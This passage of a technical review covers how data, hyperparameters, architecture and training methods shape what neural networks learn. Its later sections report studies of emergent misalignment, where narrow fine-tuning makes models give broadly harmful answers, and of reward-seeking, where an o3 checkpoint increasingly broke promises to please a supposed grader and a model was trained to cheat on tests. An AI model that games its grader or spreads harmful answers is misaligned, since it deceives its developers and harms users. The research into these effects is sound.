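A score near 0% means that the model did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The first three rows show the effect of data alone. At 10%, the seed determined whether a copy learned the format, but at 5% and above 20% it had little effect. The last row is harder to interpret because the larger model also trained for five epochs instead of two.

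Results like these make comparisons based on single runs unreliable. Suppose one setting leads to the desired rule in 40% of runs and another in 60%. With one run of each, the better setting looks better 36% of the time, the worse one looks better 16% of the time, and they tie 48% of the time. Even with 50 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, half the true difference. Many experiments on hyperparameters use three seeds or fewer.

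### Which effects are dependable?

Hyperparameters control the timing of generalisation fairly dependably. Yildirim trained a standard transformer on addition modulo 113, with ten seeds at each of two step sizes. The runs took between 32,800 and 71,600 epochs to generalise at a step size of 0.0001, and between 6,000 and 9,400 at 0.0006. All 20 reached perfect test accuracy. Timing also depends on the task. When the task was composing permutations of five objects, 2 of 10 runs had still not generalised after 100,000 epochs.

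Engineers can also count on hyperparameters to change how fast a network fits its training data, whether training stays stable, and how large the weights become. In a model as simple as the diagonal network, these effects are enough to choose between two known solutions. No comparable control is known for BERT and the grammar models, where the same settings produced different rules. Changing a setting in those models may only change the odds of learning each rule. Neither McCoy and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues varied the hyperparameters, so their experiments do not measure how large that change could be.

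Changing the training data had a larger and more consistent effect on the grammar rule than changing hyperparameters, raising the number of runs that followed the rule from none of 50 to a strong majority. The comparison is indirect, because no study here tried both kinds of change on the same task with equal effort. But there is reason to expect data to have the larger effect. When two rules fit every training example equally well, weight decay may favour the wrong one, whereas adding examples on which the rules disagree directly penalises it.

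*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the open problem of identifying which training conditions reliably lead to a particular kind of solution. The candidates it lists are initialisation scale, step size schedules and the order of the data. Another question in the agenda is how much of a model's generalisation depends on its random starting weights. For now, the practical method is to train models with several seeds and test each one on inputs where the possible rules give different answers, but this is too expensive for the largest models.

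## How far can architecture alone steer generalisation?

A network's architecture can make some rules impossible to learn, whatever the seed, optimiser or dataset, whereas changing a hyperparameter often only changes the odds of learning one rule or another. Architecture can control only certain properties this completely, and most architectural choices have a weaker influence that training can override.

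### Symmetries that hold on every input

Suppose an engineer wants a network to give the same output for an image and its mirror image. Let f be any network, and let T be the operation that mirrors an image. The engineer can use the averaged model

g(x) = ½[f(x) + f(Tx)].

Mirroring an image twice restores it, so T(Tx) = x. Therefore

g(Tx) = ½[f(Tx) + f(T(Tx))] = ½[f(Tx) + f(x)] = g(x).

This proof doesn't depend on the weights, the training data or the image, so the symmetry holds before and after training, even on images unlike any in the training set. Adding mirrored copies to the training data is weaker, because it only penalises different outputs for an image and its mirror image in that data.

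A symmetry can also determine what the training data leave open. Suppose the model in the running example, w1 + 2w2 = 5, averages its output over an input and the same input with its two numbers swapped. Its output is then ½(w1 + w2)(x1 + x2), and an exact fit requires w1 + w2 = 10/3. Many weights satisfy this, but they all compute the same function, (5/3)(x1 + x2). On the input (1, 0), the model outputs 1.67 regardless of where training starts or which optimiser the engineer uses.

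A symmetric architecture enforces its symmetry even when the true rule doesn't have it. If the rule is x1 + 2x2, the right answer is 5 for (1, 2) and 4 for (2, 1), but a symmetric model that fits the first example also gives 5 for the second. Training on both examples doesn't fix this, because the model must still give them the same output, and the best it can do under squared error is 4.5 for both. A mirror-symmetric network similarly cannot tell a "b" from a "d" in a typeface where the letters are mirror images.

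In some tasks, transforming the input should transform the output in the same way. A network M is equivariant to an operation U if M(Ux) = U M(x) for every input x. Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts because they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This is exactly true only if the image wraps round at its edges. Engineers usually pad the image with zeros instead, and those zeros can give the network information about how close a pixel is to the border.

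### Locality in diffusion models

Convolution also brings locality, meaning the output at a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) showed in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* how locality and equivariance shape the images that diffusion models generate.

Kamb and Ganguli began with a model that removes noise as accurately as possible on its training set. At each step, the model weights every training image by the probability that adding noise to that image produced the current picture, then moves the picture towards the weighted average. The closer the picture gets to one training image, the larger that image's weight becomes, so the process ends in a copy of that image. They then calculated the best possible noise removal under each restriction.

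| Restriction | Generated images |
|---|---|
| None | Copies of training images |
| Equivariance | Copies of training images, possibly shifted |
| Locality | Patches from different training images, each in its original position |
| Both | Patches from different training images, in any position |

The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels. A generated image needs only to be black or white at every pixel, with most pixels in each 3-by-3 patch matching the one at its centre. An image split by a straight line into a black half and a white half meets this condition, since a pixel beside the boundary shares its colour with five of its eight neighbours, but a white image with a single black pixel does not. Many images meet the condition, and all of them except the two training images are new.

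*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the account to pixels with a limited set of values and counts the possible images and patches. There are 2^784 black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels but only 512 patches of 3 by 3, so a modest dataset can cover many of the patches but hardly any of the images.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave it the same starting noise as trained networks and compared the results image by image. They used two convolutional architectures, a ResNet and a U-Net (which shrinks an image and then enlarges it again), on four sets of small images. For the better architecture on each dataset, the median r², the share of variation that the theory accounts for, was between 0.94 and 0.96. The theory also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so distant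 parts of a garment develop independently and the garment can end up with the wrong number of legs.

These predictions did not come from the architecture alone, because Kamb and Ganguli had to calibrate the neighbourhood size at each stage to the trained networks. For photographs of faces, the theory also matched the U-Net's images better when it kept patches in their original positions. The U-Net can draw on the whole image, including its borders, so it can use each pixel's position. It apparently did so for faces, where eyes and mouths appear in predictable places, but not for the other three datasets. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that locality itself comes from the statistics of the images.

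Locality is most useful when data are scarce. *Continuous Diffusion Transformers for Designing Synthetic Regulatory Elements* (2026) reports that removing the convolutional part of a DNA-generating transformer, trained on about 12,000 sequences per cell type, raised its validation loss by 70%. With large datasets, the bias towards locality limits how well a U-Net can model relations between distant parts of an image, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

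### Activation functions

The activation function affects how complex a network's functions tend to be. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of the functions computed by networks with random weights. ReLU units, layer normalisation and residual connections kept complexity low. Greater depth and larger weights raised it in networks with other activation functions, such as tanh and sine, while width had no effect.

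They controlled this bias by multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant α. For a ReLU and positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so in a single layer a larger α scales the output without changing its shape. A sine unit computes sin(αz), which oscillates ten times as fast if α is ten times as large.

One task was to add several whole numbers, take the remainder on division by M, and decide whether it was at most M/2. The answer flips more often when M is smaller. ReLU networks could fit the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but they generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalised for all three values of M with a suitable α, and the best α was larger for smaller M. Others failed at every α, so matching the complexity of the target was not enough.

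The constant also affected which of two features a network used. The training images showed a digit beside a coloured band, and both predicted the label. With a small α, the networks relied on the colour. They used the digit most at an intermediate α and less at larger values.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm to design the activation function. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusts that function to improve results on held-out data. The function consists of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points, so it can take almost any shape.

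For ordinary image classification, the search found little improvement over ReLU. Starting from ReLU, it produced something close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. On addition modulo 27, the designed function made the network generalise about ten times faster than it did with ReLU and almost eliminated grokking, though some networks with designed functions became less accurate if training continued.

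The researchers also built images from two tiles, an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, each of which predicted the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, it did no better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. One designed activation function shifted learning towards the photograph and another towards the digit. With enough training, however, the networks came to rely mainly on the digit again. The search also needed held-out images in which only the desired tile predicted the label, and an engineer who has such images could train on them directly.

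### Position encodings and longer inputs

A transformer's attention layer computes weighted averages over the tokens (words or parts of words) in its input. As *ExPe* (2025) points out, the layer can't account for the order of the tokens without further information, so it processes "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same way. Engineers therefore add a position encoding, and the encoding they choose affects how the model behaves on inputs longer than any in training.

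If the network learns a separate vector for each position, the vectors for positions beyond the longest training input are never trained. *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models* (2025) argues that encodings built from sine waves also extrapolate poorly, and that ALiBi does better. ALiBi weakens the attention between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them, and this rule applies unchanged at any length.

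*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that language models in which each token attends only to earlier ones can extrapolate better to longer sequences without any position encoding. The restriction itself provides some information about order, since the tenth token has nine before it and the second has only one. Another method assigns random position numbers from a wide range during training, so that training already covers the large numbers that longer sequences require.

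None of these methods guarantees the right answer on long inputs in the way that averaging guarantees mirror symmetry. They make long inputs resemble short ones, but the network still has to learn a rule that works for both. Training details can prevent this; in one study of addition cited in the same paper, dropout of 20% of the neurons severely reduced accuracy on longer sums. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) adds that techniques for extending position encodings apply only to particular architectures and don't always perform well.

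### Designing an implicit bias

An engineer can also choose a parameterisation for the bias it produces. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) works back from the desired solutions to a way of writing the weights that makes noisy training favour them.

Their starting point is a known case in which each weight of a linear model is a product, w = uv. (The diagonal network is the same model in different coordinates, because u² − v² = (u + v)(u − v).) Doubling u and halving v leaves w unchanged, so many pairs give the same model. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to w. Under gradient flow, u changes at the rate −gv and v at the rate −gu. The quantity

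χ = ½(u² − v²)

therefore changes at the rate u(−gv) − v(−gu) = 0. It keeps its starting value throughout training.

Finite steps break this conservation law. A step of size η replaces u with u − ηgv and v with v − ηgu. After expanding the squares, the terms in η cancel and leave

new χ = (1 − η²g²) × old χ.

For example, if u = 3, v = 1, g = 2 and η = 0.1, the step gives u = 2.8 and v = 0.4, and χ falls from 4 to 3.84, a factor of 0.96. A hundred steps with slopes of this size would reduce χ to about 1.7% of its starting value. At an exact fit without noise, g is zero and χ stops shrinking. Noise keeps g away from zero, so as long as the steps are not too large, χ keeps shrinking towards zero and u and v become equal in size.

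Once u = v, each step multiplies w by (1 − ηg)². The same noise then moves a weight of 0.01 a hundred times less than a weight of 1, so weights tend to stay near zero. Aladrah and colleagues measure this preference by the amount of (u, v) space available to each w when χ = 0, which is proportional to 1/|w|. They note that this geometric preference is not the probability that SGD ends at a particular w.

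To favour −1 and +1 instead, they needed a formula for w under which training stalls at those two values. They built it from the complex function ζ³ + 3ζ, with ζ = u + iv. The real and imaginary parts of such a function always have perpendicular gradients. If w is proportional to the imaginary part, gradient flow on w therefore conserves the real part. The resulting pair is

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3) and χ = u(u² − 3v² + 3).

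The function's derivative, 3(ζ² + 1), is zero at u = 0, v = ±1, where w = ±1. Under certain conditions on the noise, u shrinks to zero. Each step then changes v by −(3/2)ηg(1 − v²). For the same slope, the step at v = 0.9 is 19% as large as at v = 0. The step is zero at v = ±1, so a weight that reaches either point stays there, even if it has the wrong sign.

They tested the design on a physics problem. In a system of 60 spins, each pointing up or down, every pair has a coupling of −1 or +1, giving 1,770 in total. The task was to recover the couplings from the energies of 1,062 random arrangements of the spins. There are fewer equations than unknowns, so many sets of couplings fit exactly.

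| Method | Total error over 1,770 couplings |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear model | 893 |
| Linear model with a penalty favouring −1 and +1 | 2.4 × 10^−12 |
| Cubic parameterisation, no penalty | 3.8 × 10^−16 |

The ordinary model was wrong by about 0.5 per coupling, while the model with the designed bias and the one with an explicit penalty recovered essentially every coupling in all ten runs. The designed bias therefore worked, but for practical purposes no better than the penalty. All ten runs used the same couplings, measurements and starting weights, and differed only in the randomness of training. The researchers chose the step size and noise level by comparing a trial run's results with the true couplings, which an engineer would not normally know. They also had to add noise to the energies to keep the mechanism working.

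The model is linear, so each weight has a known meaning and the researchers could say in advance what value it should take. In a deep network, nobody knows which weight values correspond to a desired behaviour. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in ReLU networks and attention layers, which SGD breaks in predictable ways. Extending the method to deep networks would require linking those quantities to what the network computes.

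### A constraint that fits one kind of task

Yildirim designed a transformer around a known solution to modular addition. Earlier researchers had found that networks often learn this task by placing numbers round a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adding angles. The length of an internal vector is irrelevant to this method, so Yildirim rescaled the vectors passing between layers to length 1, which places them on a sphere, and also limited the size of the outputs.

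| Task | Standard transformer: mean epochs to generalise | Spherical transformer: mean epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 54,160 | 2,480 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 28,220 | 2,200 |
| Composing permutations of five objects | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs) | No run generalised within 100,000 |

On the two arithmetic tasks, training and test accuracy rose together, with no separate stage of memorisation. On permutations, the spherical networks fitted the training data perfectly but stayed near chance on the test data in all ten runs.

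The difference probably comes from the structure of the tasks. Modular addition gives the same result in either order, and its numbers can be arranged on a circle. With permutations the order matters, and the known solutions use more complicated structures. Yildirim also tried fixing attention so that all three input tokens counted equally, which removed the delay on addition but did not speed up learning on permutations. An architecture designed for one rule can thus make another much harder to learn, and this can't be seen from its training accuracy.

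### Do different architectures learn the same thing?

For large image models, changing the architecture may make less difference than these experiments suggest. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that convolutional networks and transformers perform similarly at computer vision when trained with the same computing power, amount of data and training recipe. They also describe a study in which diffusion models based on U-Nets produced nearly the same images as those based on transformers when both started from the same noise. They conclude that the architectures have similar inductive biases.

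*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found that different diffusion networks depart from the copying solution in similar ways, and that combining local patches reproduces much of this behaviour. Locality may therefore be part of what the architectures share. Kamb and Ganguli's theory still had a median r² of 0.77 with a U-Net that used attention, which is not local, against 0.48 for a model that only copies.

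But there is evidence against convergence. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) trained slightly different U-Nets on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started them from the same noise. Each architecture produced a distinct distribution of images. The small training set may explain the difference, since it leaves more for the architecture to determine, but the experiment does not establish this.

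The effect of architecture is hard to isolate. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found the same faults, including reliance on the background, in a version of Stable Diffusion built on a U-Net and a later one built on a transformer. The two versions also differ in training data, size and the way they process text, so the shared faults don't show what the architecture contributes. Marion and Wu used only U-Nets in their experiments because controlled comparisons between architectures are delicate.

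### Properties without a formula

Architecture gives the most control when an engineer can state the desired property as an equation. For example, mirror symmetry is g(Tx) = g(x), where g is the network's function and T flips the image x, and a computer can calculate Tx for any image. Few properties are this easy to state. Teney and colleagues list as open problems how to describe inductive biases beyond "complexity" and how to predict, before training, whether an architecture suits a dataset.

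Honesty shows the difficulty. Suppose a model gives the probability p(s) that a statement s is true. An engineer can force its answers on s and "not s" to add up to 1 by setting

p(s) = ½[f(s) + 1 − f(not s)],

provided that negating a statement twice restores it. This rules out one kind of inconsistency on every input. But if p satisfies the condition, so does 1 − p, which turns every true answer into a false one. The equation cannot distinguish an honest model from one that always gives the opposite answer. A definition of honesty would have to compare the model's answer with what the model internally represents as true, and researchers have no general formula for finding that in a network.

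A constraint on how a network's outputs depend on the text cannot fully express obedience to a user's intent, because two people can type the same request and want different things. Developers instead convey honesty and intent through examples and ratings of behaviour, which many different functions can fit.

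## Does the theory carry over to language models?

Most of the theorems so far describe networks that fit every training example. Language models go through several kinds of training, not all of which meet that condition. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

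### Pretraining stops short of a perfect fit

Pretraining passes over most of its text about once, so the model has little chance to memorise it. Text is also partly unpredictable, since many words could follow "She opened the". The loss therefore stays well above zero. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The muP-tuned GPT-3's validation loss of 1.98, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.98), or about 14%, for the correct token.

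A theorem about how training selects among exact fits to the data does not apply to pretraining. Implicit bias can still matter, because models with the same loss can differ in other ways. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on simplified artificial languages until they all reached the lowest possible pretraining loss. Their performance on later tasks still varied with model size, the training algorithm and how long training continued.

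The order of learning therefore matters more in pretraining than the end point, but the theory of that order is best developed for linear networks, which are very different from transformers.

### Attention as a margin problem

Some margin results extend to a single attention layer. The layer uses a matrix W to compare each token vector x with a query vector z, giving the token a score x·Wz. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the tokens.

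Suppose there are two tokens and attending to the first gives the right answer. If its score is higher by s, its attention weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.88 for s = 2 and 0.99995 for s = 10. The attention weight never reaches 1, so the loss keeps falling as W grows, as it does for a linear classifier on separable data.

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* that the limiting direction is that of the smallest W for which the best token in each training sequence outscores every other token by at least 1. If all the sequences share one query, finding this W is the earlier maximum-margin problem with differences between tokens in place of labelled inputs. If those differences are (1, 0) and (0, 2), Wz again ends up pointing along (1, ½).

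The way W is written also affects which solution training finds. If training adjusts W directly, "smallest" refers to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In transformers, W is usually written as a product of two matrices, and with a vanishing weight penalty the solution then has the smallest nuclear norm, which favours low rank.

The theorems assume one attention layer, with fixed output weights that determine which token counts as best. Gradient descent provably finds the best tokens only under extra conditions on the data or the starting point. Otherwise, it can converge to a direction that selects worse ones.

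### Next-token prediction in a linear model

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses a linear model that allows one context to have several correct continuations. Each context has a fixed vector h, and training adjusts only the matrix W that turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Take a context that appears four times in the training text, followed three times by "sat" and once by "ran". The lowest possible loss for this context is 0.56, which the model approaches by giving the two words probabilities of ¾ and ¼ and all other words zero. To do that, it needs two things:

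- The score for "sat" must exceed the score for "ran" by ln 3, or about 1.10, so that one is three times as likely as the other.
- Both scores must exceed those of all other words by an amount that grows without limit.

W correspondingly splits into two parts. One converges to finite values that reproduce the observed frequencies. The other keeps growing, and its direction approaches that of a maximum-margin solution separating the words that followed each context from those that never did.

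The theorem assumes that some W meets these conditions for every context at once. Such a W is guaranteed to exist if the context vectors are linearly independent, which takes at least as many dimensions as there are distinct contexts. The version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights has vectors of 4,096 numbers, but its training text contains billions of distinct contexts. A real model also learns its context vectors, whereas the theorem treats them as fixed. Most long contexts occur only once, so matching the observed frequencies exactly would mean memorising the text.

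### Is fine-tuning close to linear?

Fine-tuning matches the theory better. The datasets are small, a model can fit them closely, and training starts from weights that already work well and may not have to change much.

If fine-tuning hardly moves the weights, training is lazy and therefore nearly linear, and the neural tangent kernel at the pretrained weights determines the result. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Training often behaved as the kernel predicts when they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, which resembles pretraining. This did not hold for every task, and they used small training sets and models that are tiny by current standards.

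Many engineers also restrict how the weights can change. An adapter freezes a weight matrix and adds a trainable low-rank matrix to it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, a rank-32 adapter 262,144 and a rank-1 adapter 8,192. Training so few numbers is often enough, which is consistent with nearly linear training but doesn't prove it, because a low-rank change can still be large.

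In the linear approximation under squared error, gradient descent ends at the weights closest to the pretrained ones that fit the training data exactly. How far a new behaviour spreads to other prompts then depends on what those prompts share with the training examples. The running example, w1 + 2w2 = 5, illustrates this if w1 and w2 are now the changes to two pretrained weights. Suppose the first input measures features found only in medical questions, the second measures features shared by all requests for advice, and an output of 5 means a fully harmful answer.

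| Solution | Length of the change | Output on a medical question (1, 2) | Output on other advice (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Purely shared: (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Closest to the start: (1, 2) | 2.24 | 5 | 4 |

Gradient descent produces the solution in the last row, so 80% of the harmful change spreads to advice the training data never covered. The narrow solution fits the data equally well but requires a larger change.

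### Emergent misalignment

Something similar happens in real models. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mention a model that suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or even unpopular tastes in art and music can also produce emergent misalignment. So can training just a rank-1 adapter, even in a model with only half a billion weights.

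Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on implicit bias. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise it, a model's weights need to change less for it to become harmful in general than in only one domain, and the general solution is more stable. Penalising changes in behaviour outside that domain can keep the misalignment narrow, but the misalignment spreads if training continues even briefly without the penalty.

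This is the clearest case so far of a norm-based preference predicting something important about a language model, but it is an observation about particular models rather than a theorem. The table above reproduces the effect only because the shared feature is stronger than the medical one, and nobody can determine such strengths for an arbitrary behaviour before training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, come closer to a prediction. They measured how far the original model's internal activations on each test prompt were from its average activation on the training prompts. An automated judge then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the original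 models, the correlation was only −0.07.

This result fits the linear picture, in which similar prompts affect each other most, but does not test it directly, because the kernel compares gradients and Li and colleagues compared activations. The correlation also looks stronger than it would for single prompts, because they averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer of each model. The judge's scores correlated at only 0.60 with human scores.

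Their results also complicate the idea that every harmful dataset leads to the same general solution. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of each fine-tuned model. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 in the Olmo model (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). For bad medical advice and insecure code, the cosine was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

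### Can training settings keep the misalignment narrow?

Adapter rank seems to matter little. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice with a single rank-1 adapter, and again with rank-32 adapters throughout the network. Both versions became misaligned soon after training on the risky advice began. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the researchers also halved the step size and changed the scaling for the larger adapters.

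Both versions also appeared to recover after about 40 examples of safe advice, and in the rank-1 case they then resisted a second round of bad training. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the lasting recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

The number of epochs affects when misalignment appears. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used one epoch for Qwen and Llama models and three for Gemma, which was more resistant. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes in selected internal features associated with misalignment. This worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned with further training despite the penalty. None of these experiments varied the step size alone, so its effect remains unknown.

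Explicit interventions do more. Kaczér and colleagues compared several on four harmful datasets and some harmless tasks. One adds a penalty to the loss,

L + λ·KL,

where λ sets its strength and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Another, the persona vector, adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to supply it. Inoculation prompting does much the same with an instruction to be evil, which developers remove after training. The other two methods mix ordinary helpful examples into the data.

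| Method | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Still learns the narrow behaviour | Answers stay coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Persona vector | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Random helpful examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selected helpful examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

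The last method chooses examples that misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned one does. If the aligned model has a loss of 0.5 on an example and misaligned models average 1.5, the score is (1.5 − 0.5)/0.5, or 2. Becoming broadly harmful would increase the loss by the largest proportion on the highest-scoring examples. Training on these examples changes the problem in the same way as adding an example with input (0, 2) and answer 0 to the linear illustration, where the narrow solution would then be the only exact fit. The "yes" entries are relative, since the researchers say no method is perfect yet.

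The form of the harmful data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote datasets from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping their content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. As in the grammar experiments, changing the data had a larger demonstrated effect than changing the hyperparameters.

### Reinforcement learning stays near the starting model

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on answers chosen by someone else. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the ones that score above average. The model can therefore learn only from answers it already gives at least occasionally.

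This creates a preference among policies, which are ways of assigning probabilities to answers. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. B and C are both right and earn the same reward. Any policy that never chooses A is optimal, however it divides the probability between B and C. The table shows how far some of these policies are from the starting model, measured by KL = Σ π ln(π/π₀), where π is the new probability of an answer and π₀ the old one.

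| Policy | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original ratio | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always C | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

Supervised fine-tuning on an answer key that lists only C produces the policy in the bottom row. Repeatedly sampling answers, discarding the wrong ones and training on the rest produces the policy in the top row, which is the optimal policy closest to the starting policy.

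Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) called this preference *RL's Razor*. In their experiments with language models and a robot controller, reinforcement learning damaged existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did at the same performance on the new task. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. They also trained a small network on images of digits, where any even digit was a correct answer for an image of an even digit. When they supervised it with the correct answers closest to its original behaviour, it forgot less than under reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore comes from the distribution of answers the trained model gives, and reinforcement learning is only one way to reach it.

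Their proof that training reaches the closest optimal policy applies to an idealised procedure. Ordinary policy gradients can behave differently, even in the three-answer example. If the model stores one adjustable score per answer, the gradient on each right answer's score is proportional to that answer's current probability, so B's score rises faster than C's. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, it chooses B for about 96% of its right answers instead of 75%, and in the limit it always chooses B. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* lists such rich-get-richer dynamics among the ways the starting model shapes the outcome.

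The changes to the weights can also be simple. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the strongest rank-1 part of each weight update recovered over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance, and that this part changed almost linearly during training. This helps forecast the course of a training run, but reasoning benchmark scores are weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

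### Predicting gains in reward

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model called Beam, borrows from population genetics to predict the effects of reinforcement learning. Behaviours are treated like inherited traits, and how common one becomes depends on how common it was beforehand and how much reward it brings. For the reward R itself, the equation is

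dR/dt = κησ,

where κη is a constant of the training setup and σ is the standard deviation of the reward among answers to the same prompt.

To see why the result has this form, suppose training changes each answer's probability in proportion to its standardised reward, (R − average)/σ. The average reward then rises in proportion to σ, because the average of R(R − average)/σ is σ²/σ. For a task that a model either passes or fails, σ is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.3 at 10%. It is 0 at both 0% and 100%, where all the answers get the same score and training has no difference in reward to act on.

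The Beam developers fitted κη on a single run and used it to predict the gain in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, so the predictions account for about 62% of the variation. They also found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was informative about its later frequency, but that the frequency could change dramatically during training. Predicting the gains is a stronger test than most theories of deep learning have faced at this scale, but it doesn't cover behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, where implicit bias matters most.

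### Models that side with their grader

A model can earn high reward by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader will reward and producing it. Wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two policies produce the same answers, so both earn the same reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to separate them after training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the two copies should act differently.

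The researchers applied this to an early and a late checkpoint from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

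A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied between them. The evaluations involved choices as trivial as single or double quotation marks. When the grader's supposed preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, the models increasingly followed the grader. Their responses to conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

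These results show that the run changed what the model's behaviour depends on, but not that implicit bias caused the change. Real graders have flaws, and where exploiting a flaw raises the reward, a model that follows the grader scores higher than one that follows the developers' intent. The reward then directly favours following the grader, much as the labels favoured the hospital feature in the pneumonia study. To isolate an implicit preference, researchers would need a run in which the grader's scores always match the developers' intent.

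It is also unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, but did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to show which feature of the o3 run caused the effect.

### When does a general strategy win?

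One candidate is the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of reward-seeking, divides a model's answers into those that come from reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share of reward-seeking answers, S their average reward and L the average reward of the others, the total is

R = pS + (1 − p)L.

Training changes all three quantities. It raises p as long as S is greater than L, but it also improves L, the "local skill" at each task, so L can reach S before p has grown much. A habit of thinking about reward may help in every environment, while skill at one task may not carry over to others.

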